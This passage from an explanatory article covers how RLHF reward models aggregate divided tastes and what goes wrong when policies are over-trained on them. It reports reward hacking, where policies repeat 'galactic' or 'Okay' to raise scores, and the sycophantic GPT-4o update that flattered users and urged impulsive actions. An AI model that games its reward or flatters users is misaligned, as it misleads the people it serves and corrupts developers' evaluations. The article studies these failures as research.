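Medium wins, although most readers prefer terse to both alternatives. With these two groups of readers, terse would win only if more than two-thirds of all readers favoured it. *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (2025) gives a similar example with colours, in which red wins although three out of five people like blue best.

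Solving the equation for this example puts medium's score about 0.53 above terse's, and terse's about 0.99 above chatty's. Those gaps imply that 63% of readers prefer medium to terse, when only 45% do, and that 73% prefer terse to chatty, when only 55% do. The scores turn two fairly even splits into clear preferences because each response has only one score, which has to fit all the comparisons it appears in. This may partly explain why Zhang and colleagues found such large gaps on divided pairs.

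### How the data can change the winner

Nobody ranks the chatty draft first, but including it in the comparisons changes which draft wins. If annotators had compared only terse and medium, terse would have won by 55% to 45%. Medium wins 100% of its comparisons with chatty, whereas terse wins only 55%. This advantage outweighs medium's small disadvantage elsewhere once chatty drafts make up more than a tenth of the responses sampled for comparison. A developer whose model produces many long-winded drafts could therefore end up with a different house style from one whose model produces few, even if their readers were identical.

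The same problem arises when a model produces many near-copies of one answer. Halpern and colleagues describe a correction that gives less weight to responses that closely resemble many others. The correction requires a measure of similarity, and for style it is hard to say whether two paraphrases that differ in tone count as copies.

Siththaranjan and colleagues point out that annotators could also change the result by misreporting their preferences. If the 55% who like terse pretended to prefer chatty to medium, medium's Borda count would drop to 0.45 and terse would win. Paid annotators have little reason to do this, but people voting on a public site might.

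Data cleaning can also determine which tone a model learns. Many developers collect several labels per pair and keep only the majority's choice. According to Halpern and colleagues, this replaces Borda count with the Copeland rule, which ranks responses by the number of majority contests they win. Terse wins both of its contests, so it would now come first.

To explain why RLHF works so well in practice if it can overrule majorities in this way, Xiao, Shi and colleagues (2025) proved in *Theoretical Tensions in RLHF* that it respects them under certain conditions. *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (2026) gives the condition as a single annotator for each comparison. Every recorded win rate is then either 0% or 100%, and on such data the Borda and Copeland rankings are the same. This is limited reassurance, because the "majority" is then one annotator's choice,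 which can differ from what most readers prefer. In the example, a single annotator comparing terse with medium would pick medium 45% of the time.

Real reward models also can't score each response independently, because the same parameters produce every score. Halpern and colleagues describe a proof that a reward model limited to a weighted sum of fixed features can rank a response below one that every annotator likes less. Borda count is therefore an idealised account of pooled training, although Siththaranjan and colleagues found that learned scores followed it closely in a small artificial test.

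### Even splits and outvoted minorities

With only two responses, the Borda count is the share of readers who prefer each one. Suppose half of readers want a formal cover letter and half want a casual one. The best-fitting scores are equal, so training doesn't push the policy towards either style, and some other difference between the letters, such as length, may determine which it favours. The scores would also be equal if none of the readers cared about formality. Halpern and colleagues note that a developer can't distinguish these cases from one comparison per person. Two comparisons per person are enough under some conditions, if the developer records that the same person made both.

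If 70% of readers prefer the formal letter and 30% the casual one, the formal letter scores 0.85 higher. Best-of-N sampling will then choose the formal letter whenever both are available, even for the 30% who prefer the casual one.

Reinforcement learning can preserve more of a minority's taste when it penalises drift from the starting model. The ideal policy under this penalty multiplies each response's starting probability by e^(r/β), where r is the response's reward and β is the strength of the penalty, then rescales the results to add up to 1. If the starting model writes each kind of letter half the time, the policy writes the formal one 70% of the time when β is 1, 84% when β is 0.5, and more than 99.9% when β is 0.1. Developers use β to keep training stable, but it also determines how often the policy writes the letter the minority prefers. *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility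 of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* (2025) includes an example in which a fully optimised policy always returns one response even though a majority prefers another.

### The defence of a compromise

The medium draft is a reasonable choice if the company has to send everyone the same reply. Every reader ranks it first or second, whereas 45% rank the terse draft last. Borda count favours widely acceptable responses, which is arguably better than following a narrow majority when choosing a default for strangers.

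The same preference for wide acceptability can produce bland writing. Halpern and colleagues explain that critics of Borda count object to it for favouring inoffensive options over distinctive ones that some people love and others dislike. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) suggests that some models may feel like "the safe average" partly because of the loss, and not only because of deliberate safety training. This is a prediction from theory, and annotators who favour careful, thorough answers could produce the same effect under any voting rule.

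Averaging scores doesn't blend the texts themselves, so a compromise wins only when readers like it. Suppose half of readers rank formal over casual over a mixture of the two, and the other half rank casual over formal over the mixture. The mixture's Borda count is 0, and the other two tie at 0.75. The defence is therefore stronger for length, where many people will accept a middle course, than for humour, where a compromise may please nobody.

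Whether the compromise is best also depends on how strongly readers prefer one draft to another, which their choices don't show. Suppose each reader could rate the drafts from 0 to 1. The table shows two sets of ratings that fit the rankings in the example.

| | Terse fans (55%) | Other readers (45%) | Average for terse | Average for medium |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Case A | terse 1, medium 0.9, chatty 0 | medium 1, chatty 0.5, terse 0 | 0.55 | 0.945 |
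| Case B | terse 1, medium 0.1, chatty 0 | medium 1, chatty 0.9, terse 0.8 | 0.91 | 0.505 |

If readers always choose the draft they rate higher, both cases produce the same preference pairs, even though medium is much the better choice in case A and terse is in case B. Siththaranjan and colleagues proved that no method can always recover the ranking by average rating from such comparisons, however many it has. Their example is a chatbot that advises students on university admissions. Most of its users come from well-off families and slightly prefer not to read about the Pell Grant, a US aid programme for poorer students. Training on everyone's pooled preferences makes the chatbot leave out the grant, which greatly harms the few who need it.

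They also found conditions under which pooled training does rank responses by average rating. Roughly, people's departures from the average have to be independent and follow the same pattern for every response. That is plausible when annotators disagree because they are careless or tired, and it may help explain why pooled training worked well for summaries. It is less plausible for style, because most readers will probably give a plain reply similar ratings, while a joke delights some and annoys others.

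### How far pooled training can fall short

Theorists measure this kind of loss as distortion. *Distortion of AI Alignment* (Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang, 2025) defines it as the worst-case ratio of the best average rating any policy could achieve to the average rating of the trained policy. A distortion of 2 means readers might get only half the benefit they could have had.

In the model, each reader rates responses between 0 and 1, and prefers response A to response B with probability σ(k(u_A − u_B)), where u_A and u_B are that reader's ratings. k measures how consistently readers choose the response they rate higher. When k is 1, a reader who rates one response 1 and another 0 picks the first 73% of the time. When k is 5, this rises to 99.3%.

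If each person makes one comparison, no training method can guarantee a distortion below

(k/2) × (1 + e^(−k)) / (1 − e^(−k))

This is 1.08 when k is 1, and 2.53 when k is 5. In the second case, even the best method could deliver as little as 40% of the achievable benefit. More consistent readers make the problem worse because they choose in much the same way whether they care a little or a lot. When choices are noisier, a mild preference produces a nearly even split and a strong one a lopsided split, so the shares give some information about the strength of the preference.

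For large k, and with no limit on drift from the starting model, RLHF's worst case is at least about twice as bad as this minimum. Nash learning from human feedback achieves the minimum. It drops the single score and looks for a policy whose responses do at least as well as any rival policy's in pairwise comparisons. The method does not necessarily help a minority. In the three-draft example, it would always return the terse draft, which 45% of readers like least.

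Gölz and colleagues also found that RLHF's distortion could grow exponentially with k when training has to keep the policy near the starting model. Oko, Ulichney and colleagues, in *Distortion of AI Alignment Revisited*, traced this to a mismatch between the responses people compared and those the starting model tends to write. Without that mismatch, a version of RLHF that caps extreme rewards comes within a constant factor of the best possible guarantee. The paper concludes that diverse preferences alone don't usually make RLHF break down. These results are a reason to collect comparisons of the current model's own responses instead of reusing old data from other models.

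All these figures are worst cases. *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues, 2026) bases its estimate on real people, using Community Alignment, a dataset of over 200,000 comparisons of chatbot responses by more than 3,000 people in five countries. The study fitted a separate preference model to each of the 2,387 annotators who made at least 20 comparisons, using 15 features to describe the responses. These models predicted about 75% of the annotators' other choices.

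The researchers proved that pooled RLHF can have the same average effect as a lottery that picks an annotator at random for each prompt and gives the response that person would choose. This holds if the prompts in use resemble those in training, if preferences are a weighted sum of the features, and if the policy picks each response as often as the reward model predicts people would. The cover letter example meets the last condition when β is 1. With a 70:30 split, the minority does better under this lottery than under a policy that always follows the majority, but fewer readers overall get the style they want.

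On Community Alignment, a lottery that gave all annotators equal chances lost 26% of the best achievable average welfare, measured as the gain over choosing between responses at random. The loss was 16% for choices about who should receive a kidney and 42% for trolley problems, where majorities were narrower. Even under the policy with the highest average welfare, some Community Alignment annotators did worse than they would have with random choice. Wojtowicz and colleagues could prevent this by setting a minimum level of welfare for everyone, but doing so lowered the average.

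The 26% is a rough estimate, because 15 features can't capture much of what makes prose good. It also measures the shortfall from the best single policy for all readers, so it excludes any gain from treating readers differently.

### Predicting a spread of rewards

Siththaranjan and colleagues proposed a reward model that predicts how widely readers' ratings vary. In one version it gives each response an average μ and a spread s, the standard deviation of a bell curve of ratings. The formula for a preference becomes

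P(A preferred to B) = Φ((μ_A − μ_B) / √(s_A² + s_B²))

where Φ(x) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below x. A plain reply might have a small spread and a joke a large one, even if their averages are equal. Another version predicts a probability for each of several possible scores. Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, use distributions for a different purpose, to represent a reward model's uncertainty about its own scores. More data can reduce that uncertainty, but no amount of data will make readers agree.

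One label per pair gives little information about the spread, since an even split is compatible with any value of s. Zhang and colleagues therefore trained their version on all the labels for each pair, including ties and the strength of each preference. A difference in ratings of less than 0.5 counted as a tie, one between 0.5 and 1.5 as a slight preference, and a larger one as a significant preference. Training adjusted the averages and spreads until the predicted share of each label matched the annotators' labels as closely as possible. For HelpSteer2 they also built a model that predicts the share of annotators who will give each score from 1 to 5.

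They used AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) to measure how well the models spotted divided pairs. AUROC is the chance that a method rates a randomly chosen divided pair as more likely to be divided than a randomly chosen agreed pair. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect sorting gives 1. For single-score models, they treated a small gap between the scores as the sign of a divided pair.

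| Reward model | Accuracy, MultiPref | AUROC, MultiPref | Accuracy, HelpSteer2 | AUROC, HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bradley–Terry, majority labels | 66.3% | 0.46 | 68.3% | 0.48 |
| Bradley–Terry, all labels | 64.8% | 0.44 | 67.8% | 0.49 |
| Average and spread, earlier method | 53.3% | 0.55 | 57.4% | 0.57 |
| Average and spread, new method | 66.4% | 0.62 | 68.4% | 0.58 |
| Shares of scores 1 to 5 | – | – | 65.9% | 0.65 |

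The best distributional model on each dataset improved AUROC by about 0.16 over the Bradley–Terry models, with little or no loss of accuracy. On MultiPref, it beat the strongest single-score model tested, a much larger Skywork model, by 0.12. An AUROC of 0.62 still means the model puts the two pairs in the wrong order almost four times in ten. That is good enough to help a developer choose which pairs to inspect, but not to sort a dataset automatically.

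A developer who finds divided pairs can remove them from training or give them less weight. This stops the policy from learning one group's taste as if everyone shared it, but the policy then learns nothing from those pairs about the qualities on which people differ.

Siththaranjan and colleagues also used the spread to score each response by a pessimistic estimate from the bottom of its distribution. Their data combined judgements of helpfulness with judgements of harmlessness, so a helpful but dangerous answer had a wide spread. An ordinary reward model preferred the dangerous answer in 25% of tests with jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get round a model's safety training. One of the distributional models did so in 13% when scored pessimistically. Scoring tone this way would make writing blander. A joke with an average of 1 and a spread of 2 has a tenth percentile of about −1.6,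 while a plain reply with an average of 0 and a spread of 0.5 has a tenth percentile of about −0.6. The plain reply would score higher even though readers on average prefer the joke.

Even a perfect forecast of the spread would not identify which reader is present. For the cover letter, it would show that some people want formality and others don't, but the system would still have to send one letter. To choose well, the system needs information about the task, which written criteria can supply, or about the person, which a personalised reward model is meant to supply. Separate distributions for each response also leave out which tastes go together. They can show that half of readers like jokes and half like slang, but not whether these are the same people, so knowing that a reader likes one doesn't help predict whether they like the other.

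## What happens when a model is trained hard on a reward for taste

A faulty reward model can still improve a policy's writing for a while. If it usually scores clear stories above muddled ones, the policy learns to write clearer stories. Once the policy has made the easy improvements, however, exploiting the reward model's errors is often the surest way to raise its score further. The score then keeps rising while the writing stalls or gets worse, which is called over-optimisation or reward hacking.

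In 2022, Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton trained policies against reward models of several sizes and also scored the results with a separate reference model that was not used in training. According to the survey *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Model Post-Training* (2025), the gap between the two models' scores shows how far a policy exploits the quirks of its own reward model. No reference model for taste would satisfy everyone, so experiments on creative writing have to use a benchmark or another trained judge instead.

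### How a slight preference becomes a constant habit

Over-optimisation starts with features that often appear in the writing people choose but aren't why they choose it. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya et al., 2025) examined 2,500 pairs of responses from a dataset used to train many open reward models. When only one response in a pair contained jargon, annotators chose it 54.4% of the time, and when only one used a list, they chose it 65.5% of the time.

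The researchers then had a language model rewrite answers to add one feature, such as jargon, while changing as little else as possible. Three people judged each resulting pair. On jargon and vagueness, reward models trained on the dataset disagreed with the human majority more than half the time. Across five features (length, lists, jargon, flattery and vagueness), the average correlation between having more of a feature and being chosen was +0.36 for a reward model and −0.12 for people.

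The reward models did much better on lists, disagreeing with people on only about 15% of pairs. But training hard on even a correct preference can spoil a style. As with the cover letters, the ideal policy multiplies each response's starting probability by e^(r/β). Suppose that opening with a compliment adds 0.5 to the reward. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, people then choose the version with the compliment 62% of the time, a mild preference. If the starting model opens 1% of its replies with a compliment and β is 0.1, the trained policy does so in 60% of replies. If β is 0.05, it does so in more than 99%. Real training runs move towards this optimum but may stop short of it.

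The training signal does not penalize repetition across replies. The reward depends on one prompt and one response, so a model's thousandth compliment gets the same reward as its first. An annotator sees the compliment in one reply and may reasonably like it, but someone who uses the model every day reads all of them. A factual error such as a wrong date is different because an annotator can mark it down the first time it appears. A mannerism may be harmless in every pair that annotators see and tiresome only when repeated, so a more accurate reward model of the same kind would not remove the problem.

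*Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) describes an extreme case in which a reward model accidentally learned to give high scores to responses containing apologies. The policy produced more and more apologies until training collapsed.

### "Galactic" stories and "Okay" replies

Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties*, studied this kind of training in two tasks where taste matters. In one, a model wrote short stories, which were scored by a reward model trained on human preferences between stories. In the other, a model wrote a counsellor's next reply to a patient, and the reward model was trained on the preferences of clinical psychologists. The model doing the writing in both tasks was a 35-billion-parameter version of Qwen3.5. At each of 200 training steps, it wrote 16 responses to each of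 32 prompts, and training made the responses that scored above their prompt's average more likely.

The researchers tested the policy during training on outside benchmarks. For stories, they used EQ-Bench Creative Writing, in which a language model scores 96 stories on 22 criteria and the scores are then converted to a 0–100 scale. For counselling, they used MindEval, in which the policy talks to 50 simulated patients and a language model rates the conversations from 1 to 6.

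In both tasks, the reward score kept rising while the benchmark score rose and then fell. The story writer's EQ-Bench score peaked at 58.9 and ended at 54.8. By then, almost all its stories contained the word "galactic", regardless of the prompt. In counselling, the share of replies that began with "Okay" rose from almost none to about 60%.

Habits also appeared in text that the reward model never scored. The story writer produced reasoning before each story, and the share of this reasoning that mentioned r/WritingPrompts, the Reddit forum the prompts came from, rose from 1% to 59%.

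The counselling results suggest that style declines more than substance. One of the five ratings that MindEval averages covers whether replies sound natural and avoid repeated phrases and formulaic structure. This rating fell from 3.29 at the best checkpoint to 2.52 at the late ones, which accounts for about half of the total decline. Clinical accuracy fell only from 3.66 to 3.54.

One exchange shows the change clearly. A patient who had tried to pause before reacting to an irritation reported that it "kinda took over". The over-trained model began with "Okay — so here's what I'm hearing", recapped the patient's week at length, put key words in bold and offered a bulleted list of three techniques. Any of these might suit some moment in counselling, but together they are too much for a patient who had said very little.

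Models in other projects have developed similar habits when writing fiction. *LongWriter-Zero* (2025) reports a bias towards sophisticated-sounding words, and stories that kept opening with phrases such as "Early morning..." because the writing reward model reliably gave those phrases high scores. Written criteria don't prevent this. In *Rubric Curriculum RL* (2026), after training on rubric scores, a model repeated phrases more than before and included stray non-English tokens in its stories.

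### Penalties that change during training

Baldo and colleagues' remedy, Dynalize, keeps the reward model and subtracts points for bad habits as they appear:

training reward = reward-model score − 0.5 × number of penalties the response triggers

Every five steps, a large language model, GLM 5.2, reads 32 recent responses with their scores and looks for a fault that the reward model seems to reward. If it finds one in responses to at least two prompts, it describes the fault, and at most one new penalty is added to a list of penalties each time. A smaller language model checks every response against the current list. A penalty is removed when none of the sampled responses triggers it, and it can be added back if the fault returns, as happened with a penalty on overlong stories.

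| Task and benchmark | Training | Best score | Score at step 200 | Late reward score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stories, EQ-Bench (0–100) | Reward model only | 58.9 | 54.8 | 12.19 |
| Stories, EQ-Bench (0–100) | With penalties | 62.1 | 60.5 | 10.93 |
| Counselling, MindEval (1–6) | Reward model only | 3.69 | 3.37 | 1.00 |
| Counselling, MindEval (1–6) | With penalties | 3.92 | 3.80 | 0.92 |

The penalised policies scored lower on the reward model but higher on the benchmarks. They still declined slightly from their peaks, but much less than the policies trained without penalties. In counselling, the use of "Okay" spread as it had before until a penalty covering it was added. The policy now answered the patient whose irritation "took over" with a brief question about what that had looked like.

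Because GLM 5.2 reads many responses together, it can detect repetition that no single preference pair contains. But the penalties still apply to one response at a time, so a reply that opens with "Okay" loses half a point even if the counsellor has never used the word with that patient before. The method therefore suppresses a habit almost everywhere, which is cruder than allowing it occasionally.

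The penalties also reflect a particular taste. GLM 5.2 determined what counted as a fault, under instructions to look for length inflation and formulaic openings, among other things. Several of the story penalties are easy to defend, such as those against garbled text, epilogues that restate the theme, and villains who convert after a short speech. Another penalises stories that build a whole society as an allegory for one emotional lesson, though some good fiction does this.

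GLM 5.2 also judged both benchmarks, so the penalised policies may have gained partly by matching its preferences. Two other language models rated the same counselling conversations, and both put the penalised policy ahead by at least as much. The researchers report no such check for the stories, and no human readers compared the results. The fall from 58.9 to 54.8 is more reliable evidence than the rise to 62.1, because GLM 5.2 had no part in the training that produced the fall.

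Baldo and colleagues also tried two more obvious fixes on the counselling task. In one, the policy wrote up to four replies in a conversation with a simulated patient, so the reward model's input included earlier replies and it could have penalised repetition. MindEval scores still rose and then fell. One possible explanation is that the original annotators had rarely compared conversations that kept repeating the same tic, but the researchers did not test this.

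In the other, they retrained the reward model on about 15,000 new pairs, each comparing a high-scoring response without the known faults to one with at least one of them. The new reward model was 78.6% accurate on ordinary test pairs, almost the same as the original's 78.5%. The policy trained against it declined in the same way, but mostly through different habits. One new fault was a very short sign-off, such as "Night.", which seemed dismissive. Correcting known faults therefore leaves the reward model open to new ones, which can't be detected from its accuracy on a fixed test set.

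### Accurate judges and useful ones

*Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (Raychev, Lile and Rafailov, 2026) tested whether a reward model that is more accurate on fixed pairs of stories also trains a better writer. It compared generative reward models that write out their reasoning before naming the better story with others that name it immediately.

The researchers first trained a 32-billion-parameter reference model on 21,000 pairs of Reddit stories, with the story that got more votes marked as better. The model picked the story with more votes in 79% of held-out pairs. They used it to label more pairs, then trained smaller judges of 0.6 to 14 billion parameters on those pairs. Each judge was used to train a policy by online DPO. The policy wrote two new stories for a prompt, the judge picked one, and the DPO loss made the chosen story more likely. Finally, the reference model compared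 stories from different stages of training, and the researchers converted the results into Elo ratings, the system used for chess players.

At every size, the reasoning judges agreed with the reference model more often than the judges that answered directly. But the direct judges trained higher-rated policies in seven of eight matched settings; the exception was the smallest policy. The direct judges' policies had peak ratings 126 points higher on average, which corresponds to winning about 67% of comparisons. In five of the eight settings, the gap was clearly larger than the noise in the ratings.

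Even among reasoning judges, higher accuracy did not always lead to a better policy. A 4-billion-parameter judge saved partway through its own training, at 79.2% accuracy, produced a better policy than a later version at 82.3%. In another run with a reasoning judge, the policy's rating from that judge rose from 1,808 to 1,972 between steps 320 and 460, while its rating from the reference model fell from 803 to 501.

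A judge's accuracy is measured on fixed pairs of stories that people wrote, but during training the judge has to compare stories from a policy that keeps changing. Two judges with the same error rate can also produce different policies, because some mistakes change the policy much more than others. Raychev and colleagues offer this only as a possible explanation, since they did not measure which mistakes drove the results.

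Factors other than reasoning could explain this result. The reasoning judges were trained with reinforcement learning, while the others had ordinary fine-tuning on the correct verdict. The reference model also answers directly and belongs to the same Qwen3 family, so its preferences may resemble those of the judges that came out ahead. When Raychev and colleagues had a different Qwen3 model compare 80 pairs of stories from the best checkpoints, it preferred the policy trained by the direct judge in 42 of them (52.5%, with a margin of error from about 42% to 63%). It is therefore unclear whether readers would notice any advantage.

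A highly rated model could also be repetitive. With a 4-billion-parameter policy and a direct judge of the same size, 94% of the best checkpoint's stories had the same opening line. The reference model compares only two stories at a time, so it misses repetition across the full set, as do the reward models it is meant to check.

The most useful result in practice seems to be that larger direct judges trained better-rated policies, even when the judge was already bigger than the policy. Weakening the penalty for drifting from the policy's starting point, from β = 0.1 to β = 0.002, raised the peak rating from about 380 to 1,122. These ratings also come from the reference model, so they don't show how much repetition came with the improvement.

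### Length and layout

Length is the oldest and best-documented target of over-optimisation. In *Writing-Zero* (2025), a creative-writing model trained on a scalar reward wrote responses about 50% longer than those of a model fine-tuned on examples. It also appended explanations praising or justifying its own work, and these were more than three times as long as the other model's. Readers seem unlikely to want a note explaining why a story is moving, but the reward model tended to score such notes well.

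By 2026, length bias no longer always favoured long answers. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) tested five reward models on school mathematics questions, where padding an answer doesn't change whether it is right. An older model gave higher scores to long answers. Several newer ones, whose developers had curated the data to remove that preference, gave higher scores to short answers and sometimes ranked a concise wrong answer above a wordy correct one. In *Judging the Judges* (2026), most of the five LLM judges tested favoured longer responses, while Claude Sonnet 4 favoured concise ones. All five usually chose the longer response when it was more complete.

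A correction for length is therefore a choice about style, and it can overshoot. One way to detect this is to test the reward model on pairs where people preferred the shorter response. *BiasReducer* (2026) collected such pairs from Arena votes, using cases where the rejected response was at least 1.3 times as long as the preferred one and at least as heavily formatted. A reward model that does well on these pairs but badly on ordinary ones has probably learned to reward brevity for its own sake.

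To reduce a reward model's preference for long answers, Fein and colleagues found a direction in its internal representations that separated wordy answers from concise ones, and removed it before the model computed a score. In the older model, the correlation between length and reward fell from 0.61 to 0.07, with little effect on accuracy. The technique failed for agreement with mistaken users because it also reduced agreement with users who were right. Bharadwaj and colleagues instead added training pairs in which the response with the unwanted feature was rejected. The model's disagreement with people fell from 39.4% to 32.5%, so most of it remained.

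Fein and colleagues also found that reward scores depend slightly on which language model a text resembles. They measured how much more probability one language model assigned to a text than other models did, and compared this with the text's reward. The average correlation was only about 0.1, but for particular models it reached 0.2 to 0.4, either positive or negative. A reward model may therefore score one chatbot's style higher than another's. The effect is small in a single comparison, but training can reinforce it at every step.

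More troublingly, removing one bias may strengthen another. Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Bias Substitution*, trained a small Llama model on a strong reward model and subtracted points in proportion to each response's length. Responses became shorter, as intended, but they also became more confident in tone, and the model answered fewer open-ended factual questions correctly. Without the length penalty, confidence and accuracy stayed where they had been before training, so the penalty caused both changes. It stopped the model from raising its score through length, and training favoured a confident tone instead.

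Lamparth and colleagues proved that no score on a fixed set of responses can distinguish a real fix from this kind of substitution, even if the test uses each response's true quality. The difference appears only in what the policy writes after training. None of the 30 published bias-removal methods they surveyed reported the evidence needed to rule out substitution. A developer who penalises exclamation marks should therefore also check the retrained model's replies for changes in flattery, hedging and emphasis.

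### The loss of variety

A policy can also lose variety without adopting any obvious tic. The earlier calculation about compliments applies to every small preference at once, including ones nobody would defend. *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment* (Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) gives the example of two synonyms, one of which people choose over the other 55% of the time. If the starting model uses both equally, the ideal policy with β = 0.1 uses the slightly favoured word 88% of the time. The paper notes that developers usually set β between 0.01 and 0.1, and values below 0.1 would exaggerate the preference further.

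When asked for two-sentence stories about a doctor and a close relative, a model trained with DPO kept naming the doctor Amelia and giving her an ailing father. The usual remedy for this repetition is to raise the temperature, a setting that makes the model choose less likely words more often. At a temperature of 1.4, the names varied more, but one story became gibberish halfway through.

Slocum and colleagues proposed splitting the drift penalty in two. One part, with weight α, encourages variety, and the other, with weight β, keeps the policy close to the starting model. If p is the share of people who prefer a response to its one alternative, the ideal policy becomes

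π(y) ∝ π_start(y)^(β/α) × p^(1/α)

In ordinary RLHF, α equals β. Setting α to 1 would make an 80:20 preference produce roughly an 80:20 mix of responses, if β is small or the starting model writes both responses equally often. In practice, the researchers got the best results with α between β and 1, because quality suffered when they pushed variety too far. Some disagreement in preference data is error, and a policy that reproduced every split would reproduce the errors too.

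Other methods change the preference pairs, for instance by choosing varied responses as winners or by recording ties. *Direct Diversity Optimization for Diverse Successful Trajectories in Preference Post-Training* (2026) points out that these methods still work on single responses or single comparisons.

Preference training is not the only cause of lost variety, and sometimes it isn't the main one. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (Karouzos, Tan and Aletras, 2026) measured variety at each stage of training for Olmo 3, an open family of models, by generating 16 responses to each prompt and comparing their meanings. The table gives the change at each stage as a percentage of the original model's variety, averaged over 15 tasks.

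| Version of Olmo 3 | Fine-tuning on examples | DPO | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62 | −4 | +4 |
| Instruct | −38 | −23 | −5 |

The Think version was trained on reasoning from only two other models, and it lost most of its variety before any training on preference pairs. DPO reduced variety more in the Instruct version, which had more left at that stage. The final stage for both versions used rewards that a program could check, so the figures in the last column give little evidence about reinforcement learning on a reward for taste.

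Story writing started with the most variety. The original model's 16 stories per prompt amounted to about 6.9 effectively different ones, compared with about 2.6 for each finished version. Variety in wording held up much better than variety in meaning. For the Think version, the score for varied wording rose from 0.23 to 0.80 while variety in meaning fell by more than half. A developer who counts repeated phrases could miss this loss.

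An LLM judge also preferred individual stories from the finished models to the original model's stories in more than 97% of comparisons. Someone who wants one competent story is better off with a finished model, but a teacher who gives the same prompt to thirty pupils, or a novelist looking for ideas, may prefer the original model even though it is less reliable.

Training that reduces the variety in a model's default answers can also make it harder for users to get different answers by asking for them. Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer (2026), in *What Is Lost in Post-Training?*, trained models towards one side of cultural questions, such as individualism against collectivism, and then instructed them to answer from the other side. The models followed these instructions well at first, but less well as training continued, whether the method was fine-tuning, DPO or RLHF. In most failures, the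 model could no longer identify which answer matched the requested view. Training the models further to identify the matching answer restored much of their ability to follow the instructions and left their default answers mostly unchanged.

The experiment used deliberately one-sided training on values, so it is indirect evidence about tone. But it suggests that a developer who trains a chatbot hard towards warmth should check that it can still write a cold letter on request.

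### The flattering GPT-4o update

In April 2025 a problem of this kind reached hundreds of millions of people. On the 24th and 25th, OpenAI released an update that made GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, strikingly sycophantic. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions on the night of Sunday 27 April and began restoring the previous version on Monday. The restoration took about a day.

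The update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI's early assessment was that this and other changes, each of which had looked beneficial alone, together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. OpenAI also said that user ratings can favour agreeable replies. It has not published an experiment that separates the effects of these changes, so how much the ratings contributed is unknown.

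A thumbs-up has the same limitation as a preference pair, because it records only that someone liked one reply soon after reading it. In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, its first statement on the episode, OpenAI admitted that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and neglected how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time. A user may enjoy being told that an idea is brilliant, but stop believing the praise after the model has repeated it for many ideas.

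OpenAI's usual tests did not catch the update's sycophancy, and none of the tests used for launch decisions measured it. Offline evaluations looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, and some were concerned about its tone and style. OpenAI released the update anyway because the evaluations and user trial had gone well, and later called this the wrong decision.

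Later evidence suggests that models still easily learn to flatter during training. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) cites findings that some kinds of sycophancy grow stronger after RLHF, perhaps because preference data favour agreeable replies. Fein and colleagues gave five reward models questions that the models could answer correctly, then added a wrong suggestion from the user. The models favoured the wrong suggestion between 24% and 63% of the time.

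Replacing people with LLM judges could make flattery worse. In Bharadwaj and colleagues' tests, people chose the more flattering of two answers about half the time, while LLM judges chose it roughly 75% to 85% of the time.

OpenAI responded by allowing personality problems to block a launch, even when user tests look good, and by giving more weight to testers who spend time talking to the model. Like users, these testers experience the model's tone over many replies, while an annotator compares two responses. The company also promised users a choice of personalities, arguing that with 500 million people using ChatGPT each week, "a single default can't capture every preference".

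## Reward models built for one kind of writing or voice

A reward model for a general chatbot has to score jokes, legal summaries and condolence letters with the same parameters. Developers can instead train a separate model for a genre such as short stories, for a quality such as how specific a piece of criticism is, or for a persona that users can select. Developers hope that readers agree more about a narrow kind of writing than about writing in general.

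A specialised reward model is trained much like a general one, differing mainly in where its labels come from. Readers' votes are plentiful but measure only popularity, while editors' corrections are scarce but show what an expert would change. Experts can also rate several qualities separately. Developers can then use the reward model to test other models, pick the best of several drafts, or supply the reward for reinforcement learning.

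### Stories and Reddit votes

*LitBench* (Fein, Russo and colleagues, 2025) builds preference pairs from votes on r/WritingPrompts, a Reddit forum where users post story ideas, others write the stories, and readers upvote the ones they like. Each pair consists of two stories written for the same prompt.

Raw vote counts are misleading because a story posted early has longer to collect votes. The researchers therefore kept a pair only if the more popular story was also the newer one. They dropped stories with fewer than ten votes, and pairs whose vote counts differed by less than 25%. The longer story had more votes in 65% of the remaining pairs, so they removed pairs until that share fell to 50%. This left 43,827 training pairs from before 2023 and 2,480 test pairs from later.

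Data cleaning mattered more than data quantity. A small reward model trained on 395,000 pairs, without the rule about posting times, levelled off at about 65% accuracy on the test pairs. Another was trained on more than a million pairs that met that rule but were not balanced for length. It reached about 70% and strongly preferred longer stories.

| Judge | Accuracy on LitBench |
|---|---|
| Scalar reward model trained on the votes (Llama, 8B) | 78% |
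| Generative reward model trained on the votes, verdict only | 78% |
| Generative reward model trained on the votes, with written reasoning | 72% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, prompted | 73% |
| GPT-4.1, prompted | 70% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, prompted | 58% |

Training on the votes raised accuracy by about 20 points for a model of Llama's size. Training the generative model to write out its reasoning, using examples from GPT-4.1, made it less accurate. A scalar model reached 78%, which suggests that the scalar design alone does not explain why general scalar models scored near chance on WritingPreferenceBench. However, the training and test stories came from the same forum, so some of this accuracy must reflect that forum's taste.

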